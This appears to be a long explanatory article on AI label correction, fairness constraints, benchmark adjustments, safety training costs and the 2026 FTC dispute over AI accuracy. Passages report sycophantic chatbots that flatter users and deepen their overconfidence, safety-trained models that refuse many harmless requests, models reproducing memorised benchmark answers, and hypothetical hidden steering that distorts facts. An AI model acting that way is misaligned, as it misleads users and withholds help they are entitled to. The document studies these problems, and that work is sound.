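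The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. It later called that decision a mistake. Returning to the old model fixed a problem that had not shown up in the user trial, and may have lowered user approval in the short term, though OpenAI did not publish figures that would show the size of any drop. The testers' concern was also much vaguer than an exam result, and became convincing only after the public complained.

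Experiments have since measured both how users rate flattering responses and some of the effects on those users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,604 people who read or received advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got flattering responses rated them higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

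In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern in political conversations. Across three experiments with 3,285 participants, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain.

A reward model trained on the participants' ratings would give higher scores to the flattering responses, and correcting it for flattery would lower its accuracy on those ratings. The measured effects are also imperfect labels. Someone who was in the right may have no reason to apologise, and people's stated intentions just after a conversation may not match what they do a month later. Neither study trained a reward model on these effects, so it is unclear how much using one would improve a policy.

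### Corrections to the test itself

Benchmark developers can also correct the scores instead of the models. AlpacaEval uses a language model judge to compare each model's answers with those of a reference model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) introduced an adjustment for answer length. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the prompt and the difference in length, then calculates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

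Length-Controlled AlpacaEval tested its length adjustment by telling one model to be either brief or wordy. Depending only on this instruction, the model's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is useful evidence because the votes come from a different source, but the voters like long answers too, so agreement with them can't show that the adjustment removed the right amount of length bias.

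Chatbot Arena introduced its own adjustment, called style control, in August 2024. The leaderboard already used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn votes into scores. Style control adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases:

d = r(A) − r(B) + c₁ × (length difference) + c₂ × (heading difference) + …

Fitting the formula to the votes gives the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on, along with the models' scores. A model no longer gets credit for votes that the formula attributes to style. Length had by far the largest coefficient. Applying style control to the same votes lowered GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini in the ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

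Both adjustments treat length and format as irrelevant to quality. A policy trained with a reward model corrected on the same basis will tend to do better on a length-controlled leaderboard than on an ordinary one. If some users needed the longer answers, the correction and the test will share an error, much as when Oliveira e Silva and colleagues repaired training and test labels with the same method. A gain in a length-controlled win rate is good evidence that a policy is not winning through wordiness, but weaker evidence that it has kept all the useful detail.

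Audits of answer keys need no assumption about style, because someone checks each answer. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues had experts re-examine questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They estimated that 6.49% of the questions contain errors, including wrong answers in the key and questions with no clear answer. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, and estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers.

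Coding benchmarks mark a solution as correct if it passes automated tests, but these tests can reject working solutions or accept faulty ones. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, that its models often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that reject working solutions. In *UTBoost* (2025), Boxi Yu and colleagues wrote more tests for SWE-bench and found 345 faulty solutions that the original tests had accepted. Correcting these results affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

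A model can match even a wrong answer key if the key was in its training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench tasks or their published solutions from memory. A correction that reduced memorisation could therefore lower a model's score without making it worse at programming.

Auditors who check only the questions that models fail will find answer keys that reject right answers but miss those that accept wrong ones. Fixing the keys they find can only raise scores, even if the original test was too generous overall.

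## Corrections that give up accuracy for a value

The fairness constraints in the previous section could raise true accuracy because they offset errors in the labels. When the labels are right, a value constraint has no errors to offset, so any accuracy it takes away is a real loss.

### What one rate for two groups costs

Suppose a car insurer has two equal-sized groups of customers. Each year 10% of group A and 20% of group B make a claim, and the insurer's records are perfect. A new law requires the insurer to quote everyone the same rate.

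Squared error is a common way to score a predicted probability q. The error is (1 − q)² if the customer makes a claim and q² if not. When the true claim rate is p, the average works out as

expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from chance, since nobody knows which customers will crash. The second is the penalty for quoting a rate other than the true one.

| Rule | Rate for A | Rate for B | Error for A | Error for B | Average error |
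|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | 10% | 20% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| One rate | 15% | 15% | 0.0925 | 0.1625 | 0.1275 |

The law raises the average error by 0.0025, or 2%. This increase of 0.0025 is the square of the five-point gap between each group's true rate and the shared rate, so if the groups differed by half as much, the increase would be a quarter as large.

Cleaner labels will not remove this loss of accuracy, because the two groups really do make claims at different rates, 10% and 20%. If the records had been wrong and both groups had really made claims at a rate of 15%, better records would have shown that the single rate was accurate.

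A ban on using group membership need not reduce accuracy if the insurer has other information about drivers. Suppose that drivers with high mileage make claims at a rate of 25% and drivers with low mileage at 5%, whichever group they belong to. If a quarter of group A and three quarters of group B have high mileage, the groups' overall claim rates are still 10% and 20%. An insurer that prices by mileage alone has an average error of 0.1175, which is lower than with separate group rates, and using group membership as well would not lower it further.

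Group B would still pay more on average. If the law also required equal average premiums, the most accurate way to comply would be to add five points to every rate in group A and subtract five from every rate in group B. The error would rise to 0.12, and the insurer would have to know each customer's group. A rule against using a feature can therefore conflict with a rule that requires equal results.

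### The EU ruling on insurance and sex

Insurers in the European Union have faced a rule of the first kind since December 2012. A 2004 directive had required equal premiums for men and women but let member states exempt insurers. According to *CJEU* (2011), a case summary from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), the exemption applied only where relevant and accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law that used the exemption.

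On 1 March 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the court as accepting that lawmakers could introduce equal treatment gradually, with transitional periods. But a rule that let states keep the exemption worked against the directive's own aim, as the law firm HFW explains in *End to gender discrimination*. Several member states, the Council of the EU and the European Commission had opposed the court's conclusion.

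According to New Law Journal's *ECJ minds the insurance gap* (2011), the ruling makes taking sex into account discriminatory even when reliable data support the difference in price. Insurers could not have kept the exemption by improving their records, because it already required accurate ones.

The ruling also did not guarantee equal premiums. The Commission later published guidelines on which gender-related practices insurers could still use, and vLex reports that the Commission said women would not always have to pay the same as men.

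### What makes the price large or small

When a model's output leads to a yes-or-no decision, how much a constraint lowers performance depends on which decisions it changes. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. They counted the violent crimes that detention prevents and subtracted a fixed amount c for each person detained. By this measure, detaining someone is worthwhile when their probability of committing a violent crime if released is above c.

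The best rule without a fairness constraint therefore uses one cut-off for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that under three common fairness constraints, the best rule uses cut-offs that depend on a defendant's group. If the number of detainees stays the same, moving to separate cut-offs means releasing one person above the old cut-off for every person detained below it. Releasing someone with a 31% risk and detaining someone with a 29% risk adds 0.02 expected crimes. If the risks are 45% and 15%, the exchange adds 0.30. The first exchanges add few expected crimes because they involve people near the cut-off, and each further step towards equality adds more.

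They estimated the total for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, using rules that detained 30% of them:

| Constraint | Detainees who would otherwise be released | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Same detention rate for Black and white defendants | 17% | 9% |
| Same detention rate among those who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Same detention rate among those with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

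The rule with a single cut-off detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

These figures accurately measure the loss from pursuing a value only if the labels are correct, and the labels record arrests rather than crimes. If police were more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, part of the measured loss would come from biased labels. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters less for violent crime, where the racial distribution of arrests is consistent with victims' reports and offenders' self-reports.

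Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, give a more general account. For a classifier that says yes when a probability is above a threshold, the price of a constraint is

average of |probability − threshold| over all cases, counting only cases whose decision the constraint reverses

With a threshold of 50%, rejecting a job applicant with a 52% chance of success adds 0.02 to the sum, while rejecting one with a 95% chance adds 0.45. The formula holds when the best constrained classifier makes no random choices. Otherwise, it needs an extra term.

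A fairness constraint doesn't reduce accuracy until it becomes binding. Tightening it beyond that point lowers accuracy, and under the fairness measures covered by the proof, each further step loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. How soon accuracy starts to fall depends on how closely the target and the sensitive feature are related. For example, requiring equal hiring rates for men and women will reverse many confident decisions if the information that predicts success in a job also reveals an applicant's sex, but few or none if the two are unrelated.

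Menon and Williamson stress that the problem itself, not the technique, sets this minimum loss of accuracy. A better algorithm can avoid any loss beyond the minimum, but lowering the minimum requires adding information or relaxing the constraint. Experiments in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) fit the predicted pattern. On four standard datasets, accuracy stayed fairly stable under weak and moderate fairness penalties and dropped visibly under strong ones, although results on the smallest dataset were erratic.

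The loss of accuracy also depends on how it is measured. If the insurer in the example only had to decide whom to accept, and turned away anyone with a claim rate above 25%, it would accept both groups with or without the law. The law would then raise the squared error without changing any decisions.

### When the price is close to zero

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examines four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places. One, in Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The others concerned housing inspections in San Jose, school dropouts in El Salvador and a crowdfunding site for teachers.

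Among people in the Kansas programme who later returned to jail, the ordinary models identified white people at a rate 40–100% higher than Black people. The researchers set a separate cut-off for each group so that the programme would reach the same share of people in need in each. They measured precision, the share of selected people who were in need, on later data not used to train the models. The gap between Black and white people almost disappeared, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes.

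A likely reason is that many people had risk scores close to the cut-off, so exchanging some for others lowered precision only slightly. The result may not hold beyond these programmes, and a one-point loss of precision among 500 people is still five people. But a team that assumed the loss would be large would have left a large disparity in place to avoid a very small one.

Property taxes are another case in which accuracy and fairness can rise together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) used 26 million home sales from 95% of US counties. Counties tax homes according to their estimated value, but most assessors have little information about each home, so their estimates tend to be too close to the local average. As a result, owners of cheap homes pay too much tax and owners of expensive homes pay too little.

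When Smith and colleagues simulated assessments with more information about each property, accuracy usually improved, and in more than 99% of those cases fairness improved too. They were improving models that were far from the most accurate possible, as the insurer did by adding mileage, rather than constraining a model that had already reached that limit. Menon and Williamson's minimum loss of accuracy still applies to a model that already makes the best use of the available information, but many models in use don't make the best use of it.

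### What safety training costs a language model

Developers also train language models to refuse dangerous requests, even ones they could answer well. This training can damage other abilities. *Safety Tax* (2025) named this problem and measured it in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Training two such models on short, direct refusals lowered their reasoning accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Training on a second safety dataset damaged reasoning less but also improved safety less.

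More recent work suggests that much of this loss is avoidable. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the damage came from the wording of the safety examples. People or other models had written them, so they differed from what the trained model would write itself. The researchers had the model rewrite each example in its own words, discarded failed rewrites, and trained it on the result.

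Before safety training, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts. After training on three safety datasets, the averages were:

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safety, original examples | Safety, rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
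| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy but lowered safety by three points. With R1-ACT, it recovered more than half, and safety did not change. The original losses were therefore due more to the training examples than to refusing harmful requests. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, and a loss of 9 to 16 points remained in every case.

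Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training procedure instead. They define the safety tax as the fall in average reasoning performance, or zero if performance does not fall. Their method trains on safety and reasoning tasks together and compares the two adjustments that each training step would make to the model. Write s for the adjustment that improves safety and r for the one that improves reasoning. If they conflict, meaning that s·r is negative, the method replaces s with

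s − (s·r / r·r) r

In two dimensions, let r be (1, 0) and s be (−1, 2). Then s·r is −1, r·r is 1, and the corrected safety adjustment is (0, 2). This keeps the part of s that does not affect reasoning and drops the part that works against it. The guarantee is only approximate because it relies on a linear approximation of each small step's effect, and the errors can accumulate over many steps.

Results for three model sizes were close to cost-free on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge:

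| Model size | General score, before → after | Safety score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9% → 47.4% | 31.0% → 82.7% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% → 64.8% | 44.0% → 92.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% → 73.8% | 65.8% → 94.3% |

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defined the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice and noted that even the best remedies left a slight loss. Two of these three models show no loss on average, although the extra training on reasoning tasks may have hidden a loss.

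After safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused far more harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%, a change that reasoning tests alone would not have shown. Adding harmless examples to the training data lowered the rate to 22.3% but also lowered safety by about three points.

Unlike the insurer's loss, these false refusals are avoidable in principle. The insurer can't charge one rate without overcharging group A, but safety training is meant to prevent help only with harmful requests. A model that could always tell harmful requests from harmless ones would not need to refuse any harmless ones. Most of the measured performance loss occurs because models can't yet do this or because training disrupts unrelated abilities, and better methods can reduce both problems.

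### When the lower score is the aim

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts.

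Moonshot intended that 9.5-point fall. The drawback is whatever else the model lost, and the company wanted to keep the model's general programming skills, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. So the cuts can't have ruined its coding, but measuring how much coding ability it lost would also require a score for the uncut version.

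Some of the lost hacking ability may also have been useful, because the skill that lets an attacker exploit a flaw can help a company find the flaw in its own software first. Moonshot itself argues that open models help more organisations do this. The 9.5-point drop can therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers.

After the cuts, the model was still capable and outscored its predecessor, which had solved 33.3% of the same tasks. Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It measured a higher score, 85.7%, for DeepSeek's rival open model.

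### Questions of fact and questions of value

An insurer that charges everyone 15% can still know and report that the groups make claims at different rates, because the law constrains the price and not the insurer's beliefs. Corrections to language models often fail to separate stating facts from recommending actions, because the same model does both.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, divide tests of bias into descriptive, normative and correlation tests. Descriptive tests use questions with a factual answer, such as whether the US military draft applies to women. Normative tests use questions about what should happen, and the answers depend on a stated value. Correlation tests measure associations, for example by having a model complete "The woman worked as", without specifying whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it ought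 to be.

"Fairness through Difference Awareness" reports that 32 of 37 existing fairness tests for language models rewarded models for treating groups alike. It introduces eight new tests, four descriptive and four normative, with 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions but not in the other half. One question asks which headwear a shop with a no-hats rule might forbid a job interviewee to wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

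They scored ten models on two measures. Difference awareness is the share of the first half of the questions on which a model picks the right group. Contextual awareness reflects how often a model that singles out a group is right to do so. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, which had scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on existing fairness tests, rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure.

The researchers then retested three of the larger models with instructions that developers use to reduce bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in every case except a test about grounds for asylum. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups where they should not.

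The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better, and multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model writes in conversation. The distinction between descriptive and normative questions still matters when interpreting a lower score. On a descriptive question, denying a real difference is an error, and the team can't justify it in the name of equal treatment unless it wants the model to misstate facts. On a normative question, the score measures agreement with the values of whoever wrote the test. One normative test covers whether particular groups deserve extra efforts to raise their numbers in an occupation, and a user who opposes affirmative action would reject its answer key.

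### Why people accept the price, and how they can state it

The argument for the EU rule is based on rights. The European Women's Lobby (2011), which supported the Test-Achats ruling, grounds it in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. On this view, a careful driver should not pay more because other people of the same sex crash more often, and more accurate crash statistics would not justify the higher price.

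Another reason to give up accuracy is that the accuracy measure leaves out some consequences. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that lending more to minorities could eventually spread wealth more productively, even if it costs the lender money at first. Detaining a parent who is a child's only carer does more harm than the model accounts for, because the model treats every detention as equally harmful. For open models, the damage may be permanent, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

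The same paper also gives reasons not to accept the loss of accuracy. A single cut-off is a form of equality because it holds everyone to one standard. Under separate cut-offs, a court could release a Black defendant and detain a white one who posed the same risk, and US courts would probably subject such a rule to their strictest review. There may also be ways to reduce the harm that sacrifice less, such as collecting better data, detaining fewer people from every group, or supervising defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

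Another objection is that these corrections hide inaccuracy. The insurer's 15% looks like a prediction, but it is not the best estimate for anyone whose group is known. Suppose each claim costs €1,000, so everyone pays €150, and half of group A cancels because this is too much. The average cost per remaining customer rises to about €167. An insurer that had come to treat 15% as everyone's true risk would not expect the loss.

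The insurer should use 10% and 20% to forecast its costs, charge the rate that the law requires, and say which is which. Keeping the forecast separate also lets others judge whether the value is worth the lost accuracy. Voters can use the Broward County estimates to see roughly how much violent crime each version of fairness might add, and someone who thinks a 9% increase is too much may still accept 4%.

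Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a normative test for language models has to specify its values so that people can contest them. They criticise instructions that simply tell a model to be unbiased, because a developer can use one without deciding what an unbiased answer would be.

Moonshot came closer to this standard than most developers. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls its account of how it measured and reduced the model's hacking ability frank and unusual for a product launch. The company gave its reason and the scores from before and after the reduction. Outsiders can't check the higher score unless an evaluator gets private access to the original model, because publishing that model would release the hacking ability Moonshot was trying to withhold.

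## The US dispute over whether bias correction makes AI less accurate

In the United States, the difference between removing an error and imposing a value may affect whether a company has broken the law. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that could "force AI models to produce false results", according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026).

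This wording presupposes that the outputs were true before anyone changed them, which is the point in dispute when a model was trained on flawed labels.

The FTC responded on 1 July 2026 with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* and took public comments until 31 July. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposal.

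### What the FTC counts as accurate

The FTC argues that by marketing AI as a tool for solving problems, companies have claimed that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Customers therefore expect a system to pursue the goal they give it. The FTC treats accuracy as part of that goal unless the company says otherwise, but does not define accuracy or say how to measure it.

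Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits practices that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. Under the FTC's theory, a company may break this law if it secretly steers its system towards a goal that customers didn't ask for and don't expect. The company's motive is irrelevant, so obeying a state law is no defence.

The FTC's main example is a hypothetical company that secretly trains a model to distort its answer to a factual question. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the company does this to correct what it believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. In another example, a developer alters outputs because Colorado might otherwise hold it liable for unequal results between groups.

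The theory does not cover ordinary errors. A made-up fact that results from a model's technical limits is not deception in the FTC's sense, although a company might deceive people if it misstated how often this happens. The FTC also accepts that AI systems pursue several goals at once and that customers often expect them to.

The FTC therefore separates errors from steering by asking whether the company made a deliberate design choice. If biased records give a model wrong labels, and it underrates one group of job applicants as a result, nobody intended the error, so the theory doesn't obviously cover it. Yet a developer who corrects the scores has made a deliberate choice. On a fair reading, this is not steering, because the correction serves the accuracy that customers expect. But the developer might have to prove that, and the model could appear less accurate after the correction if it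 is tested against the old records.

A company can avoid liability by telling customers what its system prioritizes. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains that a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and that the notice must be more prominent the further the system departs from what customers expect. When the correction is a value constraint, this disclosure resembles the earlier advice that an insurer should keep its forecast separate from its price.

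The notice is a poor remedy when a correction removes an error. According to the FTC, it must make clear that the company is putting other objectives ahead of the ones customers asked for or would expect. A developer whose correction made its scores more accurate would then be wrongly telling customers that it had given up accuracy for something else.

### When a hidden correction misleads the user

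Suppose a landlord buys a screening tool that its developer advertises as the most accurate forecast of missed rent. Reliable records show that 20% of tenants in one group miss a payment. The developer worries about unequal approval rates and quietly lowers the forecast for that group to 10%. The landlord accepts 100 of these tenants and expects 10 to miss a payment, but 20 do.

The landlord paid for a forecast but received one that had been adjusted to serve a policy. The policy may be good, and the law may even require it, but that doesn't make the forecast accurate.

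The same thing can happen when a developer tells a chatbot to avoid stereotypes and the chatbot then denies a real difference between men and women, as in the tests described earlier. The user gets a false answer with no sign that anyone has changed it.

Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, criticizes the agency's proposal but accepts this part of its case. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), he agrees that a company can deceive consumers by not telling them that its system's real aims differ from the company's claims in a way that matters to them.

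The evidence that developers secretly train models to distort facts is thin. Sayyed points out that the FTC relies mainly on one news report about an employee's remarks. The FTC also cites a finding that people accept AI outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time. Sayyed notes that this may show that people rely on AI, but it doesn't show what they believe about its training. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) adds that the FTC cites no documented case of a company deceiving a consumer by trying to comply with civil rights protections or state AI rules.

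### When the correction makes the tool more accurate

Now suppose that only 10% of the group miss a payment, but the records show 20% because they list other people's debts under some of these tenants' names. The developer makes the same change, from 20% to 10%. This time the landlord gets the right number. With the uncorrected tool, the landlord would have turned away people who pay their rent.

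Mistakes of this kind occur. The American Civil Liberties Union notes in its comment (ACLU, 2026) that the FTC itself took action against RealPage, whose automated screening tool had wrongly linked some prospective tenants to criminal records.

Consumer and civil rights groups base their reply on such cases. Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center says in its *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that testing AI systems and removing bias makes them "more accurate, not less". The Lawyers' Committee and eight other organisations say that bias is itself a source of inaccurate outputs. In a joint comment, State Attorneys General (2026) reject what they see as the FTC's premise, that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable.

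Williamson's claim is too broad. It can hold when the labels are biased, as with the student grades, but not when the labels are accurate and a constraint forces a model that already makes the best use of them to change its predictions. The centre's argument works best for the systems it describes, which learn from records of past discrimination.

In the ACLU's example of a biased system, whether correction would reduce accuracy also depends on the target. A LinkedIn algorithm recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Those recommendations were errors if the algorithm was meant to find the best-qualified candidates, as the ACLU assumes. But if it was meant to predict who would apply, search behaviour may have been useful evidence, and ignoring it could have made the predictions worse.

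The Lawyers' Committee gives the example of a tenant screening system that approves white applicants and rejects "similarly situated" Black applicants. It says the FTC's theory would lead to the bizarre conclusion that a company deceives people by fixing this. If "similarly situated" means equally likely to pay, the system is wrong about some applicants, and fixing it raises accuracy. The dispute is harder when the records show different payment rates for the two groups and people disagree about whether the records are right.

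The FTC's case therefore depends on accurate labels, and the civil rights groups' reply depends on flawed ones. Labels are accurate in some systems and flawed in others, so neither argument can support a general rule about bias correction. The Lawyers' Committee also doubts that automated decision systems can reliably predict human behaviour at all. That is a reason to distrust advertised accuracy, but bias correction can still make an unreliable system less accurate.

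### Free speech and the power to judge accuracy

Other objections would stand even if every label were correct. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, thinks the FTC has no power to police such steering even if the agency could prove it happens. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* that the agency may regulate commercial speech, such as advertising, but that most chatbot answers are not commercial. They accept that a product recommendation would be deceptive if it hid a financial interest.

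Some participants in the dispute compare chatbots to encyclopedias and news channels. The *Encyclopedia Americana* of 1922 promised accuracy and impartiality, but the FTC has never policed an encyclopedia for either. In 2004 its chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he could not do so without evaluating the news itself. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a government may correct the balance of private speech because it considers that speech biased.

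Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading sales claims, not the outputs themselves. Szóka and colleagues answer that nobody can judge a claim of accuracy without judging the accuracy of the outputs. Sayyed adds that the Supreme Court has not decided whether the choices developers make in training an AI model count as protected expression.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) similarly objects that the FTC would judge which outputs are accurate enough, and warns that vague wording would make it easier for officials to pressure developers informally. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) agree with the FTC in *Public Comment re* that state AI laws raise free speech problems, but they don't want one federal regulator to replace many state ones.

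Sayyed proposes a narrower rule that would answer some of these objections. The FTC would act only on claims it can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. A persuasive essay or advice about a marriage has no single best version, so there is no standard for measuring distortion. Preference data has the same problem when annotators want different things. The landlord's forecast would probably still fall under this rule, because it can eventually be checked against rent records.

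Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies its principle unevenly. Its examples of improper steering mostly concern equity and left-wing ideology, while a footnote exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. Yet an undisclosed safety rule also keeps users from getting what they asked for. In practice, users usually notice a refusal but not an altered fact. But that is an argument about concealment, and it would apply equally to a safety rule that secretly made answers worse.

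The ACLU distinguishes speech from conduct. It thinks the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what a chatbot may say, but not discrimination in hiring, lending or housing, which states can regulate even when software makes the decision. The FTC's two main examples fall into different categories, because the "historical injustices" case concerns answers to questions and Colorado's law concerns decisions about people.

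The ACLU also argues that consumers may reasonably expect AI tools to obey anti-discrimination laws. If they do, a correction required by such a law would not mislead them, even if it made the tool somewhat less accurate. The FTC assumes the opposite about what consumers expect. Surveys could help settle the question, but the ACLU's evidence that people want AI to treat them fairly does not show what a landlord expects from a forecast.

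### Colorado's law and federal preemption

The Colorado General Assembly's original act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defined algorithmic discrimination to include an unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of traits such as age, colour or disability. The word "impact" matters because a tool can affect groups unequally even when its forecasts are accurate. The FTC reads the act as imposing a broad duty to avoid outputs that lead to such treatment or impact, including through a customer's foreseeable use of them.

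The act never took effect in that form. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the act forced developers to discriminate. On 27 April a federal court barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing it until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had decided the case. In May the legislature replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189, which PPC Land describes as a set of disclosure requirements and consumer rights for automated decisions.

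The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. PPC Land reports that the April order also covered any legislation amending the original act, so enforcement may begin later. The FTC says the new version raises many of the same concerns, because developers could still be liable when customers use their products in discriminatory ways. But the new law relies more on disclosure, so it should give developers less reason to alter an accurate forecast.

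The FTC argues that Section 5 preempts a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. Sayyed replies that the deception would come from a mismatch between the product and the company's claims about it. A developer could change its outputs to comply with Colorado's law, tell its customers, and obey both laws. The FTC's own disclosure remedy makes this possible.

This reply works whether or not the labels are accurate. If the correction makes the forecast more accurate, the customer gets what the developer promised, and if it makes the forecast less accurate, an adequate notice discloses that. Arnold & Porter notes that the FTC could still argue that laws like Colorado's obstruct the purpose of Section 5 by making hidden distortion more likely. PPC Land reported in July that no federal court had ruled on the theory.

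A further obstacle is that the document is a policy statement, which tells companies how the FTC intends to apply existing law but does not bind them or the courts. Sayyed argues that a binding national rule would require a formal rulemaking, with hearings and a body of evidence. The FTC could use that process to find out what companies promise, what customers expect and whether developers steer their systems in the way it fears.

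## Tests that show which kind of correction is being made

Suppose a team corrects its reward model for length, and accuracy on the test labels falls by 10 points. The original and corrected models choose different responses on 40% of pairs, as in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs. That example included the right answers, but a real team has to find them. The tests below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort. The first two or three may be enough for a model that only filters training data. If the scores will be used to train a policy, the team also needs to look at what that policy writes.

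### Write down the target and the expected signs

Li and colleagues point out that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because whether labels are biased depends on what the model is for. A team should therefore write down what its labels are meant to record before it changes the model.

The statement has to be specific enough that a model can fail it. For its hedging test, *One Bias After Another* specifies that a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, then a direct wrong one.

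The team should use the same note to predict which way each score will move, as in the earlier table of expected signs. If it is imposing a value constraint, it should also state the largest fall it would accept.

It should also name a source of clean labels. The right source depends on why the old labels are wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which miss low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A better instrument would fix those labels, but it would not help if the labels recorded the wrong thing, such as medical costs when the target is illness.

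The note takes little effort to write, though it may start an argument. It lets people who might disagree see which target the team chose, but it can't show that the choice was right.

### Ask blinded experts about the disputed pairs

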